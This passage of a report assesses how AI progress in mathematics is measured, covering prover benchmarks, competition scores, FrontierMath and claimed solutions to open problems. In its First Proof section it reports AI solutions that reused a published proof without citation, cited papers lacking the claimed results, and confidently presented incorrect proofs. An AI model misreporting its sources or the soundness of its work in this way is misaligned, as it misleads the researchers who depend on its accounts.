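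This is a real advance for forecasters because they now have a measure of interestingness that doesn't depend on the system being tested, and researchers could apply it to new models every year. But the main test included only theorems that somebody had thought worth putting in a library. A system exploring mathematics has to choose from a much worse set of candidates, most of them trivial variations.

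Gangloff also ran a test closer to that. A language model wrote dull variants of 1,467 singled-out results by specializing, weakening or generalizing them, and the task was to pick the original. Predictions from the features were right 62 percent of the time, but only because some features used the text before the theorem in its file, which led up to the original. Without that text, accuracy was 33 percent, against 21 percent for guessing, and even this small gain didn't carry over to new types of variant.

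Definitions were even harder to assess than theorems. Contributors list 2,735 of Mathlib's 43,306 hand-written definitions as main definitions. At picking these out, the early features scored 0.61, the language model 0.55, and later usage 0.68. The weights that worked for theorems scored 0.52, which is close to useless. Gangloff concludes that mathematicians value theorems for what they contain and definitions for what they enable. He suggests that an explorer keep new definitions provisionally and judge them by their use.

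Barkeshli and colleagues propose to judge a machine-made concept by how much people go on to use it, but citations take years to accumulate. A system could therefore meet the criteria some time before there was any evidence that it had. A forecast of automated theory exploration should specify whether its date is for the discovery or for its recognition.

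## Measuring progress on proving and formalizing stated theorems

A proof assistant can check a proof immediately, so proof search is the easiest subproblem to follow over time. Researchers can take a fixed set of theorems, hide the human proofs, and count how many each year's provers can prove. The counts are comparable only if the provers also get the same help and computing time.

### The Mizar library, 2003 to 2024

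The longest series of this kind uses the library of the proof assistant Mizar, which goes back to a talk by Andrzej Trybulec in 1973. In 2003 Josef Urban translated the library into a language that automated provers can read. In the test, a prover gets the statement of one of the library's theorems and has to prove it from premises, which are earlier theorems and definitions. In the easier version, the prover gets the premises that the human author used. In the harder version, it must find suitable premises itself among tens of thousands of candidates.

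Urban's 2004 thesis, *Exploring and Combining Deductive and Inductive Reasoning in Large Libraries*, reported that his system proved about 14 percent of the theorems in the harder version and that an existing prover proved about a third in the easier version. *Solving Hard Mizar Problems with Instantiation and Strategy Invention* (Jakubův, Janota and Urban, 2024) put the 2003 figure for the easier version at about 40 percent. The thesis figure is probably more reliable because it dates from the time of the experiments, but the starting point of the series is uncertain by several percentage points. The library was also smaller then.

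The directly comparable results in the series begin in 2013. Kaliszyk and Urban (2013), in *MizAR 40 for Mizar 40*, tested 57,897 theorems and proved 40.6 percent in the harder version. They ran fourteen combinations of a prover and a method for choosing premises, each for 30 seconds, for a total of 420 seconds of processor time per theorem. The best earlier result on the whole library was 18 percent, from a single method running for 20 seconds. Their best single method proved 27.3 percent. About 9 points of the 22.6-point gain therefore came from a stronger single method, and about 13 from running fourteen methods instead of one.

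Ten years later, in *MizAR 60 for Mizar 50*, Jakubův, Chvalovský and colleagues (2023) proved 58.4 percent of 2,896 theorems kept out of training and tuning, using the same version of the library and the same 420-second limit. With a sample of that size, the sampling error is just under two points either way. Their strongest single method proved about 40 percent in 30 seconds, roughly the share that all fourteen methods together had proved in 2013.

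| Published | Harder version | Human premises allowed | Theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | About 14% | About 33% | An earlier, smaller library |
| 2013 | 40.6% | 56.2% | 57,897 |
| 2023 | 58.4% | 75.5% | The 2013 library |
| 2024 | No new figure | 80.7% | The 2013 library |

The 2023 experiments used newer processors than the 2013 experiments, as well as four graphics cards. Jakubův, Chvalovský and colleagues call this hardware difference their main caveat, but argue that it matters little because methods that guide the search on ordinary processors did nearly as well. This addresses the concern about graphics cards but not the one about faster processors, which can do more computation in 420 seconds.

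In the 2024 paper, the widely used prover E solved only 11 percent more problems from a set of hard Mizar problems when its time limit rose from 60 to 600 seconds. The 2023 system proved about 44 percent more theorems than the 2013 one, mostly using E and a similar prover, Vampire. Faster machines alone are unlikely to explain that gain.

### How the share rose

Irrelevant premises can ruin a proof search, because the prover combines them with everything else. By 2013 the library held about 150,000 formulas, and the more successful methods gave the prover only a hundred or so.

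One method, k-nearest neighbours, finds earlier theorems that resemble the new one and collects the facts used in their proofs. For the theorem about numbers with three divisors, it would look for theorems whose statements also mention divisors and squares. Sharing a rare symbol counts for more than sharing a common one like the equals sign. In the 2013 tests, the program could learn only from proofs that came earlier in the library, as it would if someone were writing the next theorem.

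Machine-made proofs also provide new training data. Kaliszyk and Urban ran the provers, trained the premise selector on the resulting proofs, and ran the provers again with the new selections. Six passes raised the number of theorems with a machine-made proof from 27,842 to 32,165. Machine-made proofs were usually better training data than human ones, because some human proofs contain steps that are easy for people but too hard for the prover.

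Later work applied the same idea inside the prover. E and Vampire assume that the theorem is false and derive consequences until they reach a contradiction. A search can produce hundreds of thousands of consequences, and the prover repeatedly chooses which one to process next. ENIGMA, an extension of E, makes about half of these choices with a model trained on earlier searches. The model learns to distinguish consequences that ended up in a proof from those that the prover processed but didn't need.

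*Combining Learning and Deduction over Formal Math Corpora* (Urban, 2022) reports the results of one such loop. With 10 seconds per theorem, E's original strategy proved 14,933 of 57,880 theorems. After repeated rounds of proving and learning, E proved 25,397.

In the 2023 experiments, Vampire with the new premise selectors reached 53.0 percent in its standard competition mode, without ENIGMA's learned guidance. The best ENIGMA portfolio reached 57.7 percent. (Both figures are slightly inflated because the experimenters chose the best combinations on the same theorems.) Most of the rise from 40.6 percent therefore seems to come from better premise selection, newer provers and faster machines, with learned guidance adding four or five points. But the selectors had learned from proofs that ENIGMA found, so these contributions can't be fully separated.

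One theorem about the Fibonacci numbers, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, shows what a good premise can do. If m and n are primes and m divides the nth Fibonacci number F(n), then m divides no earlier Fibonacci number. The human proof in Mizar runs to 122 lines and uses induction, and the provers could not reproduce it. The premise selector instead found an earlier lemma:

$$\gcd(F(k),F(n))=F(\gcd(k,n))$$

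If k is smaller than the prime n, then gcd(k, n) is 1 and the right-hand side is F(1) = 1. So no prime can divide both F(k) and F(n), which proves the theorem.

Another task was to prove that for any number n, there is a larger prime. The prover had 328 facts available and came up with n! + 1, as in the usual textbook proof, within six seconds. Both proofs needed an idea, but people had stated the theorems and built the library that made the ideas available.

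### The 75 percent figure

The 2023 paper also reports that machines can prove 75 percent of the Mizar theorems. Its abstract says the provers achieved this using the premises of the human proofs, but the introduction says that either a person or a machine could choose the premises. The figure counts every theorem that any system proved, with no overall time limit, during a campaign that ran from April 2020 to September 2021.

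The two figures are easy to confuse. In *Percentage of Mizar theorems solved*, a June 2024 discussion among Lean users, Rute (2024) recalled Urban claiming that automated methods could solve about 80 percent. Urban replied by email that the 75 percent was a total over all attempts, including those with human premises, and that only the 58.4 percent was measured within the 420-second limit. He added that his group had usually been too exhausted to work out a time-limited version of the 75 percent figure.

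Rute reported that in his project on the proof assistant Coq, the best solver proved a little over a quarter of the test theorems. Pooling all 25 solvers raised that to half but took 25 times as much computation.

That same month, Jakubův, Janota and Urban raised the pooled Mizar total from 75.5 to 80.7 percent. They used cvc5, a prover that substitutes specific terms into general statements, to prove 3,021 of the 14,163 theorems that no other prover had proved. Urban had predicted in 2013 that provers would reach 80 percent within 20 years, but the pooled total does not fulfil that prediction because he was predicting results on the harder version with the old time limit.

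### Easy theorems and new ones

Provers tend to prove the easy theorems first. In 2013, they could prove about 55 percent of the named theorems in at least one version of the test, but the human proofs of those theorems made up only 23 percent of the lines. Each further point on the scale is therefore likely to be harder to gain. Line count is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, because a long human proof can be clumsy. One theorem had a 534-line human proof, but the prover needed only five premises because it used a symmetry with an earlier theorem.

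Testing on a fixed library also doesn't measure how well provers do on newer mathematics. Jakubův, Chvalovský and colleagues tested this on 13,370 theorems from articles that users later added to Mizar, with human premises and 120 seconds per theorem. ENIGMA proved about 44 percent of them, compared with 60 percent on the old library. Some drop was expected because ENIGMA had trained on the old library, but E without learned guidance also fell, from 38 to 28 percent, so the new theorems were probably harder.

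ENIGMA kept its advantage over plain E on the new theorems, proving 58 percent more of them than E did, compared with 56 percent more of the old ones. More than half of the new theorems used terms that were not in its training data. ENIGMA could handle these terms because it learns from the structure of formulas and does not use the names of symbols.

This is useful evidence about automated theory exploration, although people had chosen the new concepts, stated the theorems and supplied the premises.

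### Flyspeck and the Lean hammers

The other old series uses Flyspeck, Thomas Hales's project to formalize his proof of the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to pack equal spheres. *Learning-Assisted Automated Reasoning with Flyspeck* (Kaliszyk and Urban, 2012) reported that software proved 39 percent of the project's 14,185 theorems without human help, given 30 seconds per theorem on a 14-processor machine. By 2013 this had risen to 47 percent, with fourteen methods run in parallel for 30 seconds.

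Urban qualified the second figure in his interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Josef Urban on Machine Learning and Automated Reasoning*, by noting that the lemmas had to be quite easy to prove from others already in the library. A prover that closes half of the small steps in a large project saves people a lot of work, but it is still far from finding the overall proof.

Jakubův, Chvalovský and colleagues compare the 2013 figure with a later result of 66.4 percent by the program TacticToe, which had 60 seconds per theorem. That result comes from the library of HOL4, a related proof assistant, so it doesn't extend the Flyspeck series. TacticToe also searches differently, by choosing among proof procedures that experts wrote. Jakubův and colleagues acknowledge that these procedures helped it considerably, especially on theorems that need induction.

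The same problem affects recent figures for Lean. A tool that connects a proof assistant to automated provers is called a hammer. *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer* (2025) reports that a hammer proved 33.3 percent of its test theorems with premises chosen by a trained model, and 43.0 percent with the premises used in the human proofs. In *Hammering with Vampire in Lean* (2026), a different hammer proved 96,289 of 196,083 theorems, or 49 percent, in 10 seconds.

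The second hammer received the human premises, so the fairer comparison for its 49 percent is 43 percent, not the 33 percent from sixteen months earlier. Even then, the test theorems differ, because the second study used only theorems on which all the competing tools could run. All the tools together proved about 64 percent, including 21,158 theorems that only the new hammer proved.

### Formalization

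All these tests start from statements that people had already written in a formal language, which used to be slow work. Hales estimated that Flyspeck took about 20 person-years. In 2013, Urban very roughly estimated that the whole field added 10,000 to 20,000 new lemmas a year, of which 100 to 300 were more important theorems. He also cited a 1999 list of 100 well-known theorems, 88 of which had been formalized in at least one proof assistant. The list gives a simple track record, but its theorems differ enormously in difficulty and few of them remain to be formalized.

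Machine translation of ordinary mathematics into formal language has also been measured. Urban describes a 2018 experiment in which neural networks learned from about a million pairs of statements, each written once in ordinary mathematical notation and once in Mizar. The best network exactly reproduced the Mizar version of 65.7 percent of about 100,000 test statements. On test statements that did not overlap with the training data, the figure was 47.8 percent, so the higher score was partly due to memorization.

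This experiment also shows why a proof assistant can't check whether a translation preserves the original meaning. Partway through training, the network was given the statement that the limit of the sum of two convergent sequences is the sum of their limits. Its Mizar translation meant "if a sequence converges to zero, then it equals itself". This is a valid formal statement with an easy proof, so a system that counted accepted proofs would have recorded a success. The network later produced the right translation.

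By 2026, companies were reporting much larger projects, such as Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem with Claude. Lean can check the proof independently of Anthropic, and a person can easily check the statement because it involves only whole numbers and their powers. These checks don't show how much people helped or what the work cost, so those parts of the claim rest on the company's account.

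The Lean proof that OpenAI announced for the Navier–Stokes problem needs more human review. Even if Lean accepts every step, someone has to confirm that the formal definitions of a fluid's motion and of a smooth solution match those in the problem mathematicians posed.

An independent checker must also look for gaps. Lean lets an author put a placeholder where a step is unproved, and the file can still look finished. The 2026 hammer study automatically rejects proofs that contain this placeholder or depend on the theorem they are meant to prove. These checks are easy to run, and a forecaster can reasonably ask for them before counting a formalization as complete.

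### Competition problems

Competition problems are harder than most library lemmas, and many come with good human solutions to compare against. Each of the six problems at the IMO is worth seven points.

In July 2024, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had together solved four of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems. They scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. But people had translated the problems into formal language by hand, and one solution took three days, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. In July 2025, a version of Google's Gemini scored 35 points, working from the problems in ordinary language and within the contestants' time limit. IMO coordinators graded its answers. OpenAI announced the same score for an experimental model, whose answers were graded by former medallists.

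The score rose by only seven points, or one problem, but the conditions became much stricter, so the two scores understate the progress. Changes in the tools around a model more often make scores overstate progress. In December 2024, OpenAI said that its model o3 had scored over 25 percent on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems. When the research institute Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10 percent. The two tests used different versions of the model and the problem set, and OpenAI had probably allowed more computation.

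The IMO sets new problems every year, which makes it hard for the answers to leak into training data. But the difficulty varies from year to year, and six problems are too few to average this out.

PutnamBench uses a larger and more stable set of problems from the Putnam, a North American undergraduate competition, written in formal languages. DeepSeek reported in April 2025 that its prover had solved 49 of 658 problems. ByteDance reported solving more than half that summer and 88 percent in December. These are the companies' own figures, but anyone with the proofs can check them in Lean. But the problems and many informal solutions have been public for years, so a model may have been trained on a solution and only had to formalize it.

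The number of attempts is harder to verify than the proofs. If a prover has probability p of solving a problem on one attempt, its chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

$$P(k)=1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each attempt at a problem has a 1 percent chance of success, 184 attempts give an 84 percent chance of solving it, and 1,024 attempts make success almost certain. The 2025 Goedel-Prover-V2 paper reports that its model solved 86 PutnamBench problems with 184 attempts at each, and credits DeepSeek's much larger model with 47 at 1,024 attempts. A reader who saw only the totals would miss most of the improvement, because Goedel-Prover-V2 also used far fewer attempts. In other cases, a score may rise only because a model was given more attempts, with no improvement in its chance of success on each one.

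### FrontierMath and the end of a series

FrontierMath problems have definite answers that a program can check, and Epoch AI sorts them into four tiers of difficulty. Tier 4 contains research-level problems. When it opened in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model scored about 5 percent. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, as QbitAI (September 2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

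Between these dates, Epoch AI corrected the problems. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) has 43 problems, and the update addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. Faulty problems usually show up when strong models give the same answer and it differs from the answer key, or when scores stop rising well below 100 percent.

The corrections can't account for much of the rise. If 42 percent of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty and the best model of 2025 failed all of those, its score on the sound problems would have been about 9 percent instead of 5.

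Leaked answers are a more serious concern. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems and solutions, as Epoch AI disclosed in January 2025. Epoch AI withholds some solutions so that it can compare a model's scores on those problems with its scores on the rest. A model that had learned the answers would do noticeably better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI could see. For a company's own model, this comparison is more useful to a forecaster than the overall score.

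A correct final answer is also weaker evidence than a formal proof, because a model can reach the right number by guessing or through a flawed argument. Tier 4 measures how well a model answers difficult questions prepared by experts who already knew the answers.

QbitAI also reported that Astra later solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The tier went from almost entirely unsolved to saturated in fourteen months. Each of the 43 problems is worth more than two percentage points, so a much stronger model would now get about the same score as Astra.

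## Judging the record of open problems solved by AI

A system that solves an open problem can't have copied the solution from an answer key, because nobody had one. Solving open problems is therefore closer to mathematical discovery than scoring well on a benchmark is. But the record of solved problems is harder to interpret than benchmark scores, because people announce successes and seldom mention the problems on which the same system failed.

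Four questions help in judging each result:

- Who chose the problem?
- How many problems did the system try?
- How much did people contribute?
- Did the solution bring a new concept or method that others went on to use?

Terence Tao made related complaints in a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026, including that "successes are announced and failures are not" (quoted in Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*). He also complained that companies often don't disclose costs or human guidance, and that it is often unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature. He didn't list the question about later use, but it matters most for automated theory exploration, because a proof can settle one question without changing the surrounding theory or giving mathematicians a method that solves further problems.

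### First Proof

First Proof is a project in which research mathematicians test AI systems on questions from unpublished work. For the first batch, in February 2026, the organizers posted ten questions that they had already answered with proofs of at most five pages. They encrypted the answers and released them after giving the public a week to try the questions. No model could have seen the proofs in training, but participants knew that each question had a short proof, which mathematicians don't know when they work on a real open problem.

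The first batch had no formal grading and no check on whether people had helped the systems. In the organizers' own trial, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think confidently produced proofs for all ten questions, but only two were correct, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. OpenAI tried a model it was still training and announced that at least five of its proofs were probably correct, then raised the number to six. Mathematicians soon pointed out possible gaps in at least one of the six. OpenAI acknowledges in *First Proof submissions* that for some problems it used human judgment to pick the best of a few attempts, so six out of ten is not a success rate for the model working alone.

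Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe a much stricter test. They ran four systems themselves and gave each system one attempt at ten new problems, with a limit of 24 hours and no human help. Thirty experts graded 39 anonymous solutions much as journal referees would. For seven of the ten problems, at least one solution received a passing grade. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that this total combines the results of four systems, so it isn't a 70 percent score for any one of them. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* credited the best system with six or seven problems.

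The referees' reports give more information about the systems' methods than the totals do. One system solved a problem on random differential equations with a proof that differed from the human one and impressed the referees. Three systems solved a geometry problem by Richard Schwartz, all by adapting a proof he had already published for a similar problem. Some reused his labels and terminology, and two never cited the paper. The referees also noticed that AI solutions often explained routine steps in meticulous detail but gave little detail on the hardest ones, sometimes citing papers that don't contain the claimed result.

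First Proof (2026) published the results of a third batch of problems on 14 October. ProofCouncil, an academic program that calls several commercial models, answered nine of the ten correctly. GPT-6 Astra answered seven on its own. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the other scores: four for MerLean, a second academic program; three for Anthropic's Siege; and none for Humanize, which runs on an open-weight model. Wrong answers could now earn negative marks, and Siege left five problems blank.

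First Proof reports that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems in October than in June. The problems and the scoring had both changed, and with only ten problems, a gain of two could easily be luck. The fall in cost is stronger evidence of progress. OpenAI's model needed $117 of computing for the June problems and $36 for the October ones, even though the October problems had longer human proofs, of up to 12 pages. Each of the ten October problems was solved by at least one system, so the test has little room left to measure improvement.

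Even a perfect score would not show whether AI can find interesting conjectures and the right definitions. Abouzaid and colleagues write that this work is at least as important as proving, and that they have no concrete proposal for an experiment to measure it.

### Aletheia and the meaning of "open"

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogues them on a website that marks each one as open or solved. Google DeepMind ran its research agent Aletheia on 700 of the problems marked open and reported the results in February 2026. The trial is unusually informative because the number of problems attempted is public.

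Aletheia autonomously solved four of the Erdős problems it was given, or 0.6 percent. Feng and colleagues rate three of the solutions as having negligible novelty and the fourth as having minor novelty. Most of the four problems were quite elementary, although they had been open for decades. Bloom has made the same criticism of the catalogue as a test, saying that many of the Erdős problems AI has solved were obscure and that mathematicians had forgotten them until his website made them popular.

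A problem can also be marked open because nobody has found the existing solution. Feng and colleagues left one solved problem out of their ratings because it was nearly identical to a question on a 2012 selection exam for China's olympiad team. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but the model had found existing solutions in papers that Bloom didn't know about. Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation" (SiliconANGLE, 2026), and Weil deleted it.

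Aletheia's best autonomous result came from outside the catalogue. Three mathematicians had calculated some eigenweights, which are certain constants in arithmetic geometry, but couldn't determine all of them. Aletheia found the general answer without human intervention. The mathematicians had supplied the question, and a person wrote the final paper, but Aletheia chose the methods, which came from algebraic combinatorics and were unfamiliar to the three mathematicians.

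### The unit distance and Jacobian conjectures

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs in a set of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The number depends on how the points are arranged. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, while four points that form two equilateral triangles with unit sides and a shared edge give five. Erdős conjectured that for large numbers of points, the largest possible number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points.

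This case does well on later use. Quanta Magazine reported that the model used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem before, and that related techniques led to solutions of other important problems within a few days. Bloom includes it among a few AI solutions to famous problems that already had numerous papers and partial results, and calls these solutions a "watershed moment". A later project formalized the proof in Lean, so there is little doubt that it is correct.

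The other questions have poorer answers. People posed the problem, and OpenAI has disclosed little about how it obtained the result. A forecaster can conclude that such a success is possible, but can't say how often to expect one without knowing how many equally famous problems the model tried.

Two months later, a short formula resolved a much older kind of question, the Jacobian conjecture. It concerns polynomial maps, which move points using only addition and multiplication of their coordinates. Each map has a determinant, computed with calculus, that measures how much the map stretches volume near a point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. On 19 July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a counterexample in three dimensions and said it came from work with Claude Fable 5.

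An explicit counterexample is easy to check. A reader can calculate the determinant, confirm that it is constant, and verify that the map sends two different points to the same place, so it has no inverse. The human contribution is harder to assess. Mathematicians had posed the conjecture long before, and a mathematician put it to Claude. Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes a joke that the summer's results began with "one guy bullying his Claude during the World Cup final", which took place on the day of Alpöge's announcement. The joke suggests persistent prompting but doesn't record what he typed. The counterexample settles the conjecture, but the formula alone gives others no method to reuse.

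On 1 August, OpenAI announced ten more results from an unreleased version of Astra. It chose problems on whose main question there had been no progress for at least a decade, and said that each solution had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged failures on other major problems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, but the company didn't say how many.

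The cost per solution depends heavily on how many problems OpenAI tried. At $2,000 per problem, the ten solutions would have cost $4,000 apiece if it tried 20 problems and $80,000 apiece if it tried 400.

The ten results also show that announcement dates can be a poor guide to when a capability arrived. One result was a proof that non-sofic groups exist, which had long been an open question in algebra. Once people knew the answer was within reach, users got GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable to prove it too, in ordinary chat windows. Those models had been available before the announcement, but apparently either nobody had asked them the right question or nobody had persisted. A forecaster who dates each capability by its first announced success will date some of them too late.

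### Navier–Stokes and the October release

The Navier–Stokes claim raises the question of human contribution differently. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, presents a proof that fluid motion obeying the equations can develop a singularity, a point where the solution breaks down, in finite time.

OpenAI began work on 1 September, after hearing rumors that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had resolved a related problem, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. Nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, a simpler description of fluids. OpenAI then put about 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes, which generated roughly 130 billion tokens, and another model formalized the result in 17 hours.

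Even if no person added a step to the proof, people supplied information about where to look. The mathematician Martin Hairer said that everyone expected Navier–Stokes to be the next Millennium problem solved. A company with 10,000 agents to deploy learned that this problem was ready to be solved and roughly which related problem had already been solved. An AI exploring mathematics on its own would have to work that out for itself.

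The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, had not accepted the proof in the week of the announcement. Two weeks later, the mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was technically correct but had gained little from it. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the 166 pages. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, thought the proof could advance the field after serious rewriting, but said that for now it "doesn't teach us much". On that evidence, the most famous AI result of the year had brought no concept or method that others could use.

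OpenAI's next release, on 6 October, was much larger. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, October 2026) counted 722 manuscripts, while *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted 372 problems. OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63 percent of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27 percent. Only 21 percent of the results were counterexamples, so the model did much more than search for objects that break a conjecture.

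Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42 percent of the results, but four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider that many repairs normal for research mathematics.

This time the number of attempts was known. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, with some result claimed on about 9 percent of them and a full solution on about 234, or 6 percent. Leech and colleagues contrast the 9 percent with a 45 percent rate from an earlier announcement. They also estimate, very roughly, that each result cost between $100 and $1,000, far less than a swarm of 10,000 agents would cost. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders can't judge how much guidance the model received for the rest.

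### A fixed list of problems

A fairer way to estimate a success rate is to choose the problems before any system tries them and to count every failure. Epoch AI has done this twice. Its collection FrontierMath: Open Problems contains about 50 questions whose solution would be an object a program can check, such as a graph or a polynomial. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes earlier AI successes as an existence proof. The collection is meant to help answer the questions those successes left open, including how significant the results are.

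The first solution came in March 2026, when GPT-5.4 Pro found a construction for a problem on hypergraphs, which are graphs whose lines can join more than two points. AI Beat's *When an AI writes the math paper* (2026) reports that Kevin Barreto and Liam Price guided it with a prompting routine they had developed on Erdős problems. Epoch AI changed its rule for counting such collaborations in September, according to its *Open Problems*, so totals from before and after may not be comparable. The collection is also limited because 10 to 40 percent of its problems, by Epoch AI's estimate, have no solution of the required kind, and because most of mathematics requires proofs of general statements, which a program can't check this way.

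FrontierMath Erdős removes that restriction by requiring a proof or disproof in Lean. Bloom selected 68 conjectures from the 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026. He chose the most interesting and apparently most difficult ones, and included only problems whose solution by a person would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. He roughly estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this caliber, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

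Each system got one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300, 72 hours of working time and no human guidance. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture, but that solution cost $405 because Epoch AI had set the budget using another model's lower prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count it.

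They then made further attempts with larger budgets and varied settings. Across all attempts, which cost more than $220,000, Astra solved five of the 68.

| Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74, on coloring infinite graphs | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126, on prime factors of sums | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1, on sets with distinct sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
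| 548, on trees inside graphs | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571, on graphs that avoid a pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The difference between solving two conjectures and solving five came more from budget than from luck. Astra solved conjectures 74 and 126 every time, for less than $300, and every solution to the other three cost more than that. A repeat of the $300 run would therefore probably have solved two again.

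Spending more money didn't solve most of the other conjectures. Epoch AI completed 172 attempts at 56 of them, about three each, and none succeeded. Three failures are weak evidence about a single conjecture, because a system with a one-in-three chance of solving it on each attempt would still fail three times in a row about 30 percent of the time. The failures are stronger evidence about the group, because if the system had those odds on even three of the 56, the chance of it failing on all three would have been under 3 percent.

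By 29 October, people and AI systems together had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release. If the cost estimate by Leech and colleagues is even roughly right, bigger budgets don't explain such a large change in two months. A stronger model and the freedom to skip formalization are more likely explanations.

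### What each rate can estimate

The published rates run from under 1 percent to 90 percent because they describe different things.

| Trial | Solved | Rate | What the rate can estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia, February 2026 | 4 of 700 | 0.6% | One agent's yield on a catalogue of very mixed difficulty |
| FrontierMath Erdős, fixed budget | 2 of 68 | 3% | Astra's chance of solving and formalizing a hard Erdős problem for $300 |
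| FrontierMath Erdős, all attempts by Epoch AI | 5 of 68 | 7% | A minimum for what Astra can do with more money and more tries |
| FrontierMath Erdős, solved by anyone by 29 October | 17 of 68 | 25% | How fast the whole field is using up the list |
| OpenAI's October release, full solutions as claimed | About 234 of 4,000 | 6% | One unreleased model's yield on problems that OpenAI chose |
| First Proof, third batch, ProofCouncil | 9 of 10 | 90% | Success on research questions known to have short proofs |

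Only the fixed-budget run allows a fair comparison between models, since all five had the same problems and budget. With only 68 conjectures, two successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 0.4 and 10 percent, even if the conjectures were a random draw from a large pool of similar ones. Bloom chose them by taste, and seven concern the same kind of number set, so the rate doesn't carry over to geometry or algebra, or even to the rest of the Erdős catalogue.

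It also understates mathematical ability, because Astra had to write its proofs in Lean. The unit distance disproof took 18 pages in ordinary language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem the proof needed. A system that found the same proof during the Erdős test would almost certainly have spent its $300 before finishing and scored zero.

Comparing rates across trials is riskier, but one comparison clearly points to improvement. In early 2026, Aletheia solved 0.6 percent of a catalogue that included many easy and neglected problems, and its solutions contained little that was new. In late summer, Astra solved 3 percent of a list from which Bloom had tried to exclude such problems. The ratio between the two rates doesn't measure the size of the improvement, because the systems had different budgets and tools.

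None of the trials measures a system's ability to find problems, as Adamczewski and Bloom stress. They cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds formulating a crucial lemma much harder than proving it.

### How mathematicians read the results

In February 2026, Hairer told a worried student that mathematics was quite safe. He hadn't seen "any plausible example" of a language model producing a genuinely new idea or concept, according to The Indian Express' *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026). He said this three months before the unit distance result, so it is poor evidence of what he or anyone else would say now.

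By July, mathematicians' opinions had changed considerably. In early May, when Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney began preparing a public lecture for the mathematicians' congress, he felt he needed slides to persuade colleagues that language models could sometimes be useful. In *AI and humanity's long conversation*, Williamson (2026) writes that it is now hard not to see a turning point, and that the best guess is that models will keep getting more capable. Noam Alon of Princeton, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, said the models were dramatically changing how people do mathematical research.

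Jacob Tsimerman and Yu Deng, who won Fields Medals at the same congress, disagreed about AI's future role in mathematics. Tsimerman was confident that "very shortly AI will become robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians currently do", as he told Understanding AI for its article *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. Deng expected people to keep inventing theories and frameworks while AI filled in technical details, though he thought more work would count as "technical" as AI improved.

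Their real disagreement is about theory-building. Several mathematicians at the congress thought that AI would be bad at devising new definitions and frameworks. Tsimerman replied that people had first said AI would never do mathematics at all, and then that it would do contest problems but never research. His point is a fair warning against confident claims about what machines can't do. It doesn't supply a date, and none of the successes he could cite was a success at theory-building. (Tsimerman had just announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team, but his warning was hardly an advertisement.)

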